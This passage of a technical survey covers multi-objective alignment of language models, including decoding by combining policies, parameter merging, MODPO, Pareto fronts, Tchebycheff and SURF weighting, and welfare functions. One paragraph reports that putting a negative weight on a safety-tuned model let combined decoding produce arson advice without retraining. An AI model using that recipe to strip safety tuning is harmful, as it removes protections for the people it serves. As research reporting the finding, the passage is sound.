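Combining policies also depends on very small probabilities. In π₁, C's advantage over B on the first reward appears only as the difference between 0.0025 and 0.00005. At β = 0.01, C's probability under π₁ would be about 10⁻²⁶, and no trained network is likely to get such a number right. Shi and colleagues show that, in the limit of no penalty, combining the policies can fail entirely. Suppose one response scores (1, −1), another scores (−1, 1), and of the remaining two, one scores (0, 0) and the other (½, ½). The policy for the first reward always gives the first response, and the policy for the second reward always gives the second. With equal weights, the best response is the one that scores (½, ½), but the two policies are the same whichever of the remaining responses that is, so no way of combining them can identify it. The KL penalty, which developers introduced for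 other reasons, makes the policies informative enough to combine.

Two bounds limit how much the penalised objective can fall when the policies are imperfect. Let L be the largest error in the log probability of any response under any of the policies. Shi and colleagues bound the loss by 2e^C L, where C is an upper limit on the divergence KL(π_ref‖π_i). In the example this is about 138L, which is too loose to be useful when rewards range from 0 to 1. A bound in *PoEM* implies a loss of at most 2βL, or 0.2L here. Even this bound can be large, because L is the error for a whole response. An error of 0.01 per token could add up to 3 over 300 tokens, which would make the bound 0.6. Both bounds also assume the exact product over whole responses, so neither covers the error from decoding token by token.

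Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters on separate rewards. MOD generally gave better trade-offs between summary quality and faithfulness than either averaging the models' parameters or training on the weighted sum. For a chat assistant, it beat parameter averaging, by 12.8% in overall reward with three equally weighted objectives, but did worse than training on the weighted sum when balancing harmlessness and humour. These comparisons cover only reward. Shi and colleagues could not measure MOD's KL divergence because it picks the top token instead of sampling, so some of its advantage may come from moving further from the reference.

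They also combined three existing models, tuned for coding, safety and general quality. Compared with the coding model alone, weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15 raised the coding score from 41.7 to 45.1 and the school mathematics score from 33 to 44, and cut the toxicity score from 5 to 0.58. With equal weights, the coding score was only 22, lower than any of the three models scored alone. The right weights are evidently hard to guess, although trying new ones takes little compute.

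Weights may also be negative, as long as they sum to one. With a weight of 5 on a model tuned for better answers and −4 on one tuned for safer answers, MOD produced advice on committing arson. The average harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9. Anyone who has both models can therefore combine them into a harmful one without further training.

The product rule works only for weighted sums. Xiong and Singh note that it fails when the rewards are combined non-linearly, so they turn the problem into a series of weighted sums, which they can solve by decoding.

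### Rewarded soups

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) train one model per reward from the same starting point and then average the models' parameters, θ = Σ λ_i θ_i, instead of combining their outputs. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single model, and users can choose the λ_i after training by trying several values on sample prompts.

It is not obvious that this works, since a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues rely on the hypotheses that a merged model scores at least the weighted average of the separate models' scores on every reward, and that the merged models together cover the Pareto front. They prove that both hold approximately if the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters with compatible curvature, which is plausible when fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly.

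Under the same condition, soups resemble the product of policies. If the parameters barely move, the logits change almost linearly with them, so averaging parameters is nearly the same as averaging logits. Shi and colleagues note that the two are identical when the models differ only in a final linear layer. They also give an example where merging fails badly. An attention layer compares positions in the text by multiplying two sets of numbers, so flipping the sign of both sets leaves its output unchanged, but averaging the original layer with its flipped copy sets both to zero. More generally, they prove that under the KL penalty the best policy for a weighted sum need not be among the merged models, and that even if it is, the right λ_i may differ from the reward weights α_i.

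Rame and colleagues tested soups on models including a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They compared fronts by the area between each front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. Soups did slightly worse than training on weighted sums for news summaries (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better for Reddit summaries (1.176 against 1.186). Soups needed two training runs in total, while training on weighted sums needed one for every choice of weights.

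### Direct preference optimisation with several objectives

Both shortcuts need a finished policy for each reward. Another way to save effort is to make each training run cheaper, which is where DPO comes in. Rafailov and colleagues put β ln(π/π_ref) in place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. For a comparison in which labellers preferred y_w to y_l, the loss is

−ln σ( β ln[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β ln[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ).

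Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting. The set of comparisons is fixed, so the model does not have to generate responses during training.

Mixing the comparisons for several objectives in DPO and weighting their losses averages the labellers' choice probabilities, not the rewards. Suppose one response scores 3 higher than another on helpfulness and 1 lower on harmlessness. With equal weights, its combined lead should be 1, which corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. But the choice probabilities for the two objectives are 95% and 27%, and their average of 61% corresponds to a lead of only 0.45.

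Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, derive a loss that does target the weighted sum. Their method, MODPO, picks one objective k for which comparisons exist and fits ordinary reward models to the others. Write Δ for the difference between the preferred and the rejected response. In the optimal policy,

β Δ ln(π/π_ref) = α_k Δr_k + Σ_{i≠k} α_i Δr_i.

Solving for Δr_k and inserting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss

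−ln σ( (1/α_k) [ β Δ ln(π/π_ref) − Σ_{i≠k} α_i Δr_i ] ).

The sum over the other objectives acts as a margin in the loss. In the running example, let the second reward be objective k, and compare B with C. B leads by 0.6 on the second reward and trails by 0.4 on the first. With equal weights, the loss is lowest when β Δ ln(π/π_ref) is 0.1, because (0.1 + 0.2)/0.5 then equals B's lead of 0.6 on the second reward, which reproduces the labellers' choices. At β = 0.1, the policy multiplies the reference's odds of B over C by e, whereas DPO on the second reward alone would multiply them by e⁶.

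MODPO still needs a training run for each choice of weights, but each run takes less compute. Zhou and colleagues report 4.0 GPU hours per model on a safety task, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, and 9.4 compared with 34.0 on long-form question answering. On the safety task, where two pretrained reward models supplied the preference labels, one for each objective, MODPO's trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness were at least as good. Its advantage was larger at β = 0.5, though its KL divergence was somewhat higher too. All the evaluations were automatic. Zhou and colleagues caution that real preferences may not combine linearly, which would be a problem for any method that aims at a weighted sum.

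### Comparing decoding, merging and full training

The methods differ in what they cost and in what theory guarantees. The table assumes m rewards and k choices of weights.

| Method | Policies to train | Models to run per response | Relation to the optimum for the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the weighted sum | k | 1 | Exact if training succeeds |
| MODPO | k | 1 | Exact if training succeeds and the other reward models are right |
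| Multi-objective decoding | m | m | Exact for whole responses, approximate token by token |
| Rewarded soups | m | 1 | No general guarantee |

Most recent comparisons come from researchers proposing a new method. In *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, Li, Du and colleagues (2025) treat full training for each choice of weights as the upper bound. Their method compresses the specialised models into small add-on modules, merges some of these modules for intermediate weights, and trains small routers to choose among them. On a benchmark with five equally weighted objectives, soups averaged 58.2, decoding 60.0, a method that states the desired reward levels in the prompt 61.1, and their method 62.1.

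They report plain averages even when the user's weights are unequal, and this can change the ranking. With a weight of 1/3 on each of complexity and verbosity and 1/9 on each of the other three objectives, decoding has a higher plain average than the prompting method, 60.5 to 59.6. Under the user's weights, the prompting method is marginally ahead, 54.0 to 53.8. Soups come last on both measures. Li and colleagues also found that MODPO did much worse than their own method on safety data from the same collection Zhou and colleagues used, so MODPO's early results may depend on the set-up.

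Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, criticise both shortcuts because merging does not account for how the objectives affect one another during training, while decoding takes a lot of memory and can be no better than the specialised models it combines. They train models that each take several objectives into account, merge them, and guide the decoding with a second merged model that estimates rewards. They report better trade-offs than earlier methods, but their pipeline is more complicated.

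A related problem is combining skills from different domains, where the rewards apply to different prompts and need not conflict on any one prompt. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) compares merging specialised models, mixed training, and distilling specialised models into a single student. It relates the outcomes to how similar the specialised models are in behaviour and parameters.

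Hamidieh and colleagues test the product identity most directly. They trained small specialised models, mostly with 0.6 billion parameters, on separate rewards. They also trained a model on each combined reward and checked whether the token-by-token product of the specialised models matched it. For mathematics problems with rewards for correctness and length, the product came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained model's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length. The best single specialised model was off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens. With learned reward models, the product recovered 78% to 108% of the reward gained by training.

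The product matches the trained model's reward more easily than its behaviour. When the specialised models came from reinforcement learning, the product was closer in KL divergence to the trained model than the reference was for all 43 combined rewards in the main comparison. When they came from DPO on fixed responses, this was true for only 13 of 32, even though the rewards were similar. The token-level shortcut therefore seems to do much better in practice than the worst case above suggests, at least for small models trained by reinforcement learning.

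The product of policies sometimes works even when the new reward is not a weighted sum of the old ones. Hamidieh and colleagues found that 20 policies trained on 20 different rewards varied along only about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. They therefore fit the weights by regression, choosing the combination of policies whose log-ratios to the reference best match the new reward on a sample of responses. The fit on fresh samples indicates whether to trust the result. They counted a prediction as a failure if it neither recovered half of the reward gain nor came closer to the trained model than the reference was. Of the 23 predictions with a good fit, 3 failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with a poor fit. However, a rare response that exploits the new reward can ruin the prediction without affecting the measured fit if it never appears in the sample.

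## Which points of the Pareto front weighted sums can reach

Decoding, merging and MODPO all aim at the policy that is best for some weighted sum. This would be a serious limitation if some good trade-offs were not best for any weighted sum. Such trade-offs can exist if a policy must always give the same answer to a prompt, but not if it can choose its answer at random. Claims in the literature that seem to conflict can therefore both be true, because they concern different sets of policies. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *ParetoHqD* that linear weights "inherently" fail on concave Pareto fronts, while Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, and Zhong and colleagues prove that weighted sums recover the whole front.

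### Policies that cannot randomise

A deterministic policy gives one fixed response to each prompt. In the example with three responses, the three such policies always answer A, B or C, with reward vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) respectively. None of them dominates another, so always answering C is Pareto-optimal among them, but no weights select it. With weight w on the first reward and 1 − w on the second, A scores w, B scores 1 − w and C scores 0.4. The larger of w and 1 − w is at least 0.5, so C never has the highest score. If C scored 0.6 on both rewards, it would have the highest score for every w between 0.4 and 0.6. Whether any weights select C depends on whether it lies above or below the straight line between A and B.

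Qiu and colleagues show that the expected reward vectors of all stochastic policies form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, and that positive weights find all the Pareto-optimal policies and no others. In the example, the polytope is a triangle with corners at A, B and C, and the front is the side from A to B, which leaves out C. For deterministic policies, they show that weighted sums find only Pareto-optimal policies but may miss some.

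The argument in *ParetoHqD* is about single responses in a dataset. Gu and colleagues want training examples that suit a given preference, so they choose ones close to a preferred direction in reward space. A response like C never has the highest weighted sum, which is a sound reason to avoid weighted sums when selecting data. However, they define the goal of alignment as maximising a policy's expected rewards, and the front of expected rewards is not concave if policies can randomise. Their selection rule can still teach a model to answer C, which suits developers who care about each individual response.

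Language models normally sample their responses, but a model that always picks the most probable token is deterministic. It can still approximate a mixture over many similar prompts by giving response A to some and response B to others.

### Why weighted sums reach the whole regularised front

With a KL penalty the proof needs one more step, because the penalty is not linear in the policy. Take two policies π_a and π_b, and let a third policy follow π_a with probability t and π_b otherwise. Its expected rewards are exactly the weighted averages of theirs. Its KL divergence is at most the weighted average of theirs, because KL divergence is a convex function of the policy. Every entry of its regularised reward vector is therefore at least as high as the average:

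S(tπ_a + (1 − t)π_b) ≥ t S(π_a) + (1 − t) S(π_b).

At β = 0.1 in the example, the regularised vectors for always answering A and always answering B average to (0.390, 0.390), but the even mix of the two policies achieves (0.459, 0.459).

The set of attainable vectors need not be convex. With only two possible responses, for example, it is a curve. But the inequality implies that adding every vector at or below an attainable one makes the set convex, and this leaves the Pareto front unchanged.

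Through any point on the edge of a convex set runs a line (a hyperplane, with more than two rewards) that leaves the whole set on one side. The direction perpendicular to this line gives the weights of a sum that the point maximises. None of the weights can be negative, because the set extends downwards without limit, and lowering an entry with a negative weight would raise the sum indefinitely. So every point on the regularised front maximises some weighted sum, and the tilted policy for that sum achieves the point.

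The penalty also removes a problem with zero weights. Qiu and colleagues give an example of two actions with rewards (0.8, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.2). A weight of zero on the second reward makes them tie, although the first dominates the second. With a KL penalty, each weighted sum has exactly one best policy. A policy that dominated it would score at least as well on the sum, which no other policy can do, so even zero weights give a Pareto-optimal policy for the regularised vector.

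Zhong and colleagues extend the result to DPO, but random mixing does not work there. Suppose that β = 1 and the reference gives the preferred and rejected responses equal probability. One policy gives them probabilities of 0.01 and almost 0, and another gives them 0.5 each. Their DPO objectives (the negative of the loss) are about 0 and −0.69. The even mix scores −0.68, well below the average of −0.35. Averaging the log probabilities works because the DPO objective is concave in them, so the conclusion still holds for an unrestricted policy class.

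The theorem by Zhong and colleagues assumes that the trained model reaches the maximum of the combined objective for every choice of weights, and that the policy is unrestricted, meaning the model can represent every probability distribution over responses. No network of fixed size satisfies the second assumption, although Zhong and colleagues call both easy to satisfy. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10¹³ three-token responses, thousands of times the number of parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model. If a network cannot represent a mixture of two of its own policies, its front can bend inwards, and weighted sums can miss points just as they do for deterministic policies. A provider could get around this by picking one of two models at random for each request, but would have to keep both.

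*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) replaces the second assumption with hidden convexity, which means that a problem becomes convex after a one-to-one change of variables. For example, when an agent makes a sequence of decisions, the penalised objective is concave in how often the agent takes each action in each state, though generally not in the policy itself. The proof for this case covers finite tables of states and actions but does not extend to neural network parameters.

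### Tchebycheff scalarisation

Tchebycheff scalarisation can reach points on a front that bends inwards. It compares each reward with an ideal value z_i, at or just above the highest value that any policy can attain on that reward, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

minimise max_i α_i (z_i − R_i(π)).

With z = (1, 1) and equal weights in the example, always answering A has shortfalls of 0 and 1, so its largest weighted shortfall is 0.5. Always answering B also gives 0.5. Always answering C has shortfalls of 0.6 and 0.6, which gives 0.3, so C is now the best deterministic policy. If randomising is allowed, the even mix of A and B does better, with 0.25.

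Qiu and colleagues prefer the Tchebycheff rule even for stochastic policies, because it offers better control when the front has flat sides. Without a KL penalty, a weighted sum always chooses A if the first reward's weight is above 0.5, and all mixtures of A and B tie if the weights are equal. Tchebycheff weights of 0.8 and 0.2 instead select the policy with expected rewards (0.8, 0.2). However, when several policies minimise the largest shortfall, some of them may be dominated. Qiu and colleagues show that a unique minimiser is always Pareto-optimal, and the KL penalty guarantees uniqueness when all the weights are positive.

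The penalty also rounds off the flat side, so weighted sums can select the points between A and B. Applying the Tchebycheff rule to the regularised vector at β = 0.1, again with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, gives expected rewards of about (0.75, 0.23). A weighted sum with weights of about 0.57 and 0.43 gives the same policy. The Tchebycheff rule therefore reaches no new points on the regularised front, but its weights mean something different.

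This equivalence requires taking expectations before comparing shortfalls. For reinforcement learning, Zhong and colleagues instead compute the largest shortfall for each response and then average. With equal weights and β = 0.1, the policy that optimises this version answers C 79% of the time in the example. Its expected rewards are 0.42 each, below the untrained reference's 0.467 even before subtracting the penalty. Zhong and colleagues' theorem does not cover this version. They judged the Tchebycheff rule less suitable for reinforcement learning because the highest possible reward is hard to determine, and their reported Tchebycheff results all use DPO.

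### Even weights and uneven coverage

Even if each point on the front can be reached with some choice of weights, evenly spaced weights may leave large parts of the front unexplored. The table shows the expected rewards in the example for weights from 0.5 to 1 on the first reward. Weights below 0.5 give the mirror image.

| Weight on the first reward | Expected rewards, β = 0.1 | Expected rewards, β = 0.5 |
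|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.484, 0.484) | (0.471, 0.471) |
| 0.6 | (0.830, 0.149) | (0.542, 0.401) |
| 0.7 | (0.955, 0.036) | (0.610, 0.335) |
| 0.8 | (0.987, 0.010) | (0.674, 0.275) |
| 0.9 | (0.996, 0.003) | (0.731, 0.222) |
| 1.0 | (0.998, 0.001) | (0.780, 0.178) |

At β = 0.1, raising the first reward's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 increases that reward by 0.35, but raising the weight from 0.9 to 1 increases it by only 0.003. At β = 0.5, equal changes in weight produce nearly equal changes in reward, but the policy stays close to the reference and never gets near either extreme. A user who asks for "80% helpful, 20% harmless" would get almost no harmlessness at β = 0.1 and a fair amount at β = 0.5.

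The weights fix the slope of the front at the chosen point, not the point's position. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the policy is at the point where a small gain in the first regularised reward lowers the second by four times as much. On a nearly flat front, many different weights lead to almost the same corner.

Jiang and colleagues calculate how fast the regularised vector moves along the front as the weight w changes. For a single prompt with two rewards, the speed is

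v(w) = (1/β) √(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var_w(r₁ − r₂),

where Var_w is the variance under the tilted policy for that weight. A policy that gives nearly the same response every time has almost no variance, so changing its weight hardly moves it. In the example at β = 0.1, the speed is about 6.0 at w = 0.5 and 0.07 at w = 0.9.

Adding up the speed from 0 to w gives the length of the front between those weights. Dividing by the total length gives the fraction Φ(w), and SURF picks the weights at which Φ equals 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. For five policies at β = 0.1 in the example, these weights are about 0, 0.433, 0.5, 0.567 and 1, and the expected first rewards are 0.00, 0.23, 0.48, 0.74 and 1.00. Evenly spaced weights would give 0.00, 0.02, 0.48, 0.98 and 1.00.

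Nobody knows Φ before training, so SURF estimates it during training. It starts with evenly spaced weights, trains each policy for a while, and updates its estimate from the distances between neighbouring reward vectors. It then chooses new weights and continues training from the existing policies. Jiang and colleagues prove that the error in this estimate shrinks to a floor proportional to 1/N², where N is the number of gaps between policies. The proof covers two objectives and assumes hidden convexity, a trade-off that never vanishes along the front, and sufficiently accurate training at each round. Even spacing also depends on the rewards' units, since multiplying one reward by ten changes which points are equally far apart.

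Researchers often use hypervolume to compare sets of policies. They choose a reference point that is worse than every policy on every reward, and measure the area (or volume) of all the vectors that lie between that point and at least one of the policies. A larger hypervolume is better, and sets score higher when their policies are close to the front and spread along it. In the example, with (0, 0) as the reference point and using expected rewards, the five SURF policies have a hypervolume of 0.35 and the five evenly weighted ones 0.25. The even mix of A and B alone would also score 0.25, and the complete unpenalised front would score 0.5.

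Jiang and colleagues tested SURF on Reddit summaries with a language model of 0.5 billion parameters, one reward for quality and one for factual faithfulness, and β = 0.05. SURF and evenly spaced weights received the same amount of training per policy. The standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring policies, divided by the average gap, was 0.65 with evenly spaced weights and 0.30 with SURF. Hypervolume rose from 3.76 to 4.03 with SURF, but each figure had a standard deviation of over 0.3 across ten batches of 64 prompts. The improvement in spacing is therefore much clearer than the improvement in quality. Rewarded soups reached a hypervolume of only 0.75. In a simpler test, where an agent trades the value of treasure against travel time, soups had the most even spacing of all the methods but fell short of the front, so spacing should be judged alongside a measure of quality.

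*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that divide a simulated city's resources among competing demands and adapt to the user's weights. The agents act deterministically in the tests, and some of the fronts bend inwards, so the researchers train their own agents with a smoothed version of the Tchebycheff rule. They point out that an agent can achieve a high hypervolume while landing near the front only some of the time, so they also report the share of an agent's results that none of its other results dominates, and a score for whether the results follow the stated preferences. Both measures matter to a user who sets the weights once and gets a single policy.

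### Training one model for every weight

SURF still trains a separate policy for each weight vector. *Panacea* trains one model that takes the weights as an input. It builds on low-rank adaptation, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix W₀ of the network and learns a small correction to it. Zhong and colleagues write the correction as a product of three matrices:

W = W₀ + U Σ Vᵀ, with Σ = diag(σ₁, …, σ_k, sα₁, …, sα_m).

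The numbers σ₁ to σ_k control changes that every user shares. The remaining entries are the user's own weights α_i, multiplied by a scale s that is learned separately for each matrix. For each batch of training data, the algorithm draws a random weight vector, inserts it into every matrix, and updates the rest to improve the objective for that vector. A user can then change the trade-off without further training by inserting new weights. Every fixed scale that Zhong and colleagues tried gave much worse fronts than the learned scale.

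Zhong and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models for helpfulness and harmlessness with k = 8. With reinforcement learning, the hypervolume was 915 compared with 517 for rewarded soups on one model, and 840 compared with 519 on another. With DPO, the advantage was much smaller (0.322 to 0.319, and 0.337 to 0.318). In one comparison, the single model beat 11 models, each trained separately for its own weight vector. The separate models therefore can't have reached their optima, which shows how far ordinary training can fall short of the theory. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning about one objective helped with the others.

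Their largest experiment has ten objectives: humorous, philosophical, sycophantic, helpful, concise, creative, formal, expert, pleasant and uplifting. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer the same instructions in each style, then trained the model to imitate the answers, with each style's loss multiplied by its weight. They evaluated 715 weight vectors, every combination in steps of 0.25. The hypervolume was 0.12, compared with 0.01 for rewarded soups. Because hypervolume multiplies across dimensions, a twelvefold difference in ten dimensions is about 28% per objective if the advantage is spread evenly.

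This experiment used neither reward models nor a KL penalty, so the policy that minimises its weighted sum of imitation losses is the weighted average of the ten styles' distributions, not a tilted policy. With equal weights on "humorous" and "concise", the ideal model would be humorous half the time and concise the other half. The experiment is good evidence that one network can respond to ten weights at once, but little evidence of how well the method balances ten learned rewards.

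### Letting gradients choose the weights

Another family of methods chooses the weights during training and changes them at every step. Let g_i be the gradient of objective i, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that objective fastest. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for non-negative weights c_i, adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

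minimise ‖c₁g₁ + … + c_mg_m‖².

If the shortest combination is not zero, a small step along it improves every objective. If it is zero, no small step can improve all of them at once, and the model is at a Pareto-stationary point.

With ten objectives and ten billion parameters, comparing all the gradients takes about 10¹² operations per step. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, a method that avoids this comparison. The paper derives an upper bound on the length of the combined gradient that depends on only one number per objective, its advantage, which measures how much better a sampled response scored than a baseline. PAMA replaces negative advantages with zero, then chooses the weights cᵢ that minimise (c₁A₁ + … + c_mA_m)². The solution is to put all the weight on the smallest advantage. Advantages of 0.5 and 0.2 therefore give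 a weighted sum of 0.2, and advantages of 0.9 and −0.1 give a weighted sum of 0.

The simplification can discard useful information. In the three-response example, suppose the baseline is the reference's average rewards. A is better than the baseline on the first reward and worse on the second, B is the reverse, and C is slightly worse on both. If PAMA applies its rule to each response separately, all three contribute zero and training stops immediately, even though moving probability from C to A and B equally would raise both expected rewards.

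He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point if the gradients change smoothly, the learning rate is small enough and the rewards are bounded. But their proof treats the policy's probability as a single number, while a real update has to balance many responses with the same weights. Stationarity is also necessary but not sufficient for Pareto optimality. For example, without a KL penalty, a model that answers C almost every time has gradients close to zero on both rewards, although the even mix of A and B dominates it. With the penalty, if the probability of each response can be adjusted separately, any stationary point that gives every response some probability is a tilted policy and therefore Pareto-optimal. This guarantee no longer holds when responses share parameters, as they do in a neural network.

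In an experiment with GPT-2 (125 million parameters), He and Maghsudi rewarded film reviews for being positive and long. PAMA scored 2.32 for sentiment and 1.42 for length, compared with 1.62 and 1.23 for a fixed weighted sum. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model rewarded for harmless and long answers, the results were a trade-off:

| Method | Harmlessness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| PAMA | 0.44 | 3.14 |
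| Fixed weighted sum | −0.13 | 5.35 |
| Approximate MGDA | −0.28 | 9.08 |

He and Maghsudi say PAMA effectively optimises both rewards, but none of the three methods dominates another, and the larger experiment used a single random seed. A different fixed weight might also have produced PAMA's trade-off. Users can't choose a particular point on the front, because PAMA's weights depend on the advantages that arise during training.

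## Welfare functions: rewarding balance instead of the sum

Like PAMA, a welfare function lets the weights change during training, but towards a stated goal. It gives the whole reward vector a single score, and a gain in a low reward can raise that score more than an equal gain in a high one. Economists developed such functions to compare distributions of well-being among people.

### Power means

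Most of the welfare functions that researchers apply to language models are power means. For positive entries z_i and weights α_i that add up to 1,

W_p(z) = (Σ α_i z_i^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1.

At p = 1 this is the weighted average, or utilitarian welfare. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, Π z_i^α_i, which economists call Nash welfare. As p goes to −∞ it becomes the minimum, or egalitarian welfare, and maximising it is called the max-min rule. The table uses equal weights to compare an unequal vector with an equal one that has a lower average.

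| Welfare function | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Nash welfare (p = 0) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Minimum (p → −∞) | 0.10 | 0.40 |

*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) shows that any welfare function satisfying five axioms ranks utility vectors in the same order as some power mean. The first three axioms are that welfare rises when any entry rises, stays the same when people's labels are swapped, and varies continuously. The fourth is that people who are equally well off under two options do not affect how the options rank, and the fifth is that multiplying everyone's utility by the same number does not change the ranking. The function equals a power mean if, in addition, doubling every entry doubles welfare and a vector of ones scores 1. Finally, the Pigou–Dalton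 principle requires that welfare never fall when entries move closer to their average and the average stays the same, which rules out p > 1.

Some reasonable functions fail one of the axioms. The minimum does not rise when a higher entry does, so it belongs to the family only as a limit. The generalised Gini function sorts the entries and gives the largest weight to the lowest. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it gives (0.9, 0.1) a score of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. Its ranking of two options can depend on the utility of a person who is equally well off under both, because that utility affects other people's positions in the order. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) use the function in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* to steer trained agents towards balanced outcomes.

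### Combining before or after averaging

Combining the rewards before or after averaging makes no difference for a weighted sum, but the order can change the policy completely for other welfare functions. The table shows the results of using the minimum in each order for the three-response example, with β = 0.1 and the penalty subtracted afterwards.

| What training maximises | A | B | C | Expected rewards | Average of the lower reward in each response |
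|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected minimum (per response) | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.965 | (0.404, 0.404) | 0.386 |
| Minimum of the expected rewards | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 | (0.484, 0.484) | 0.062 |

Per-response aggregation combines the two rewards into one, which is 0 for A and B and 0.4 for C. The optimum is the ordinary tilted policy for that reward, which gives C about 55 times as often as A. Under expected-vector aggregation, the optimal policy splits most of its probability between A and B.

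The first policy suits the risky medical question, and the second suits two groups with different tastes who both use the model often. Expected-vector aggregation also averages over prompts, so it lets a model favour one group on some topics and the other group on other topics.

The per-response policy above treats the two rewards just as equally as the welfare of expected returns does, and it does so within nearly every response. Siddique and colleagues' claim that only the welfare of expected returns guarantees fair treatment across objectives is therefore too strong as a general rule. Xiong and Singh introduce their problem with the per-response formula but then optimise the expected vector, so readers cannot tell from a stated welfare function alone which policy to expect.

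In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi argued for avoiding the problem by using a weighted sum. He assumed that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, that society does so too, and that society prefers one gamble to another whenever everyone does. He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites this argument to justify average utility as the goal of alignment.

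The two versions of the minimum each break one of these assumptions. The per-response minimum ranks C above a coin toss between A and B, although both groups expect 0.5 from the toss and only 0.4 from C. The minimum of the expected rewards ranks the toss above C, as both groups do, but it also ranks the toss above both A and B. An expected-utility maximiser who is indifferent between A and B must also be indifferent to tossing a coin between them. Someone who thinks the toss is fairer than choosing A will reject the expected-utility assumption, and with it Harsanyi's conclusion. The theorem also does not determine the weights or how to compare one person's units with another's. It is about combining people's preferences, so it does not cover rewards that measure qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

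### Finding the weights from the welfare function

Welfare functions other than the average are not linear, but maximising one over expected rewards still gives the tilted policy for some weighted sum. Let π* maximise W(R(π)) − β KL(π‖π_ref) for a smooth W, and let w be the gradient of W at R(π*). Then w_i is the rate at which welfare rises with expected reward i.

Now follow some other policy π with a small probability t, and π* otherwise. Expected rewards change in proportion to t, so welfare changes by about t Σ w_i (R_i(π) − R_i(π*)). Because KL divergence is convex, it rises by at most t (KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π*‖π_ref)). The change cannot improve on π*, so dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero gives

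Σ w_i R_i(π) − β KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ Σ w_i R_i(π*) − β KL(π*‖π_ref).

This says that π* is also the best policy for the weighted sum with weights w. It is therefore the tilted policy

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( Σ w_i r_i(y)/β ).

Conversely, if W is concave, a tilted policy whose weights equal the gradient of W at its own reward vector is the optimum, because a concave function never rises above its tangent. The same weights apply to every prompt.

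For a power mean, the weights are w_i = α_i (W_p(z)/z_i)^(1−p), where z is the reward vector at the optimum. A reward gets more weight than α_i if it is below the overall welfare level W_p(z), and less if it is above.

The three-response example is symmetric, so equal weights are right for every symmetric welfare function. To distinguish between these functions, we can make the reference policy favour A, with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and keep β = 0.1.

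| Welfare function of the expected rewards | Weights found | A | B | C | Expected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.687 | 0.229 | 0.084 | (0.721, 0.263) |
| Nash welfare | 0.457, 0.547 | 0.496 | 0.408 | 0.095 | (0.535, 0.446) |
| Minimum | 0.445, 0.555 | 0.452 | 0.452 | 0.096 | (0.490, 0.490) |

With equal weights, the policy keeps most of the reference's bias towards A. Maximising the minimum removes the bias by shifting the weights slightly, to 0.445 and 0.555, but a developer could hardly have guessed those numbers.

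The weights have to change gradually along with the policy. If a developer starts from the policy for equal weights, computes the Nash weights at its reward vector, and retrains fully with those weights, the expected rewards jump from (0.721, 0.263) to (0.02, 0.97), and the next round swings back. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) gives a gradual method for agents that take sequences of actions. Each iteration uses the gradient of the concave objective as a temporary reward, improves the policy a little, and recomputes the gradient. When the environment has a suitable low-dimensional structure, a version that reuses old data comes within ε of the optimum, plus an error that depends on the class of policies, after a number of trials proportional to about 1/ε². This matches the dependence on ε for ordinary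 reinforcement learning.

### Placing the penalty inside or outside

Xiong and Singh put the penalty inside the welfare function and maximise W(S(π)), where each entry has already lost β KL(π‖π_ref). The same argument then shows that π* maximises

Σ w_i R_i(π) − (Σ w_i) β KL(π‖π_ref),

with w now the gradient at S(π*). Dividing by Σ w_i gives a tilted policy with weights w_i/Σw, which add up to 1. Developers can therefore build it as a product of the separate policies without a correction for the reference, once they know the weights.

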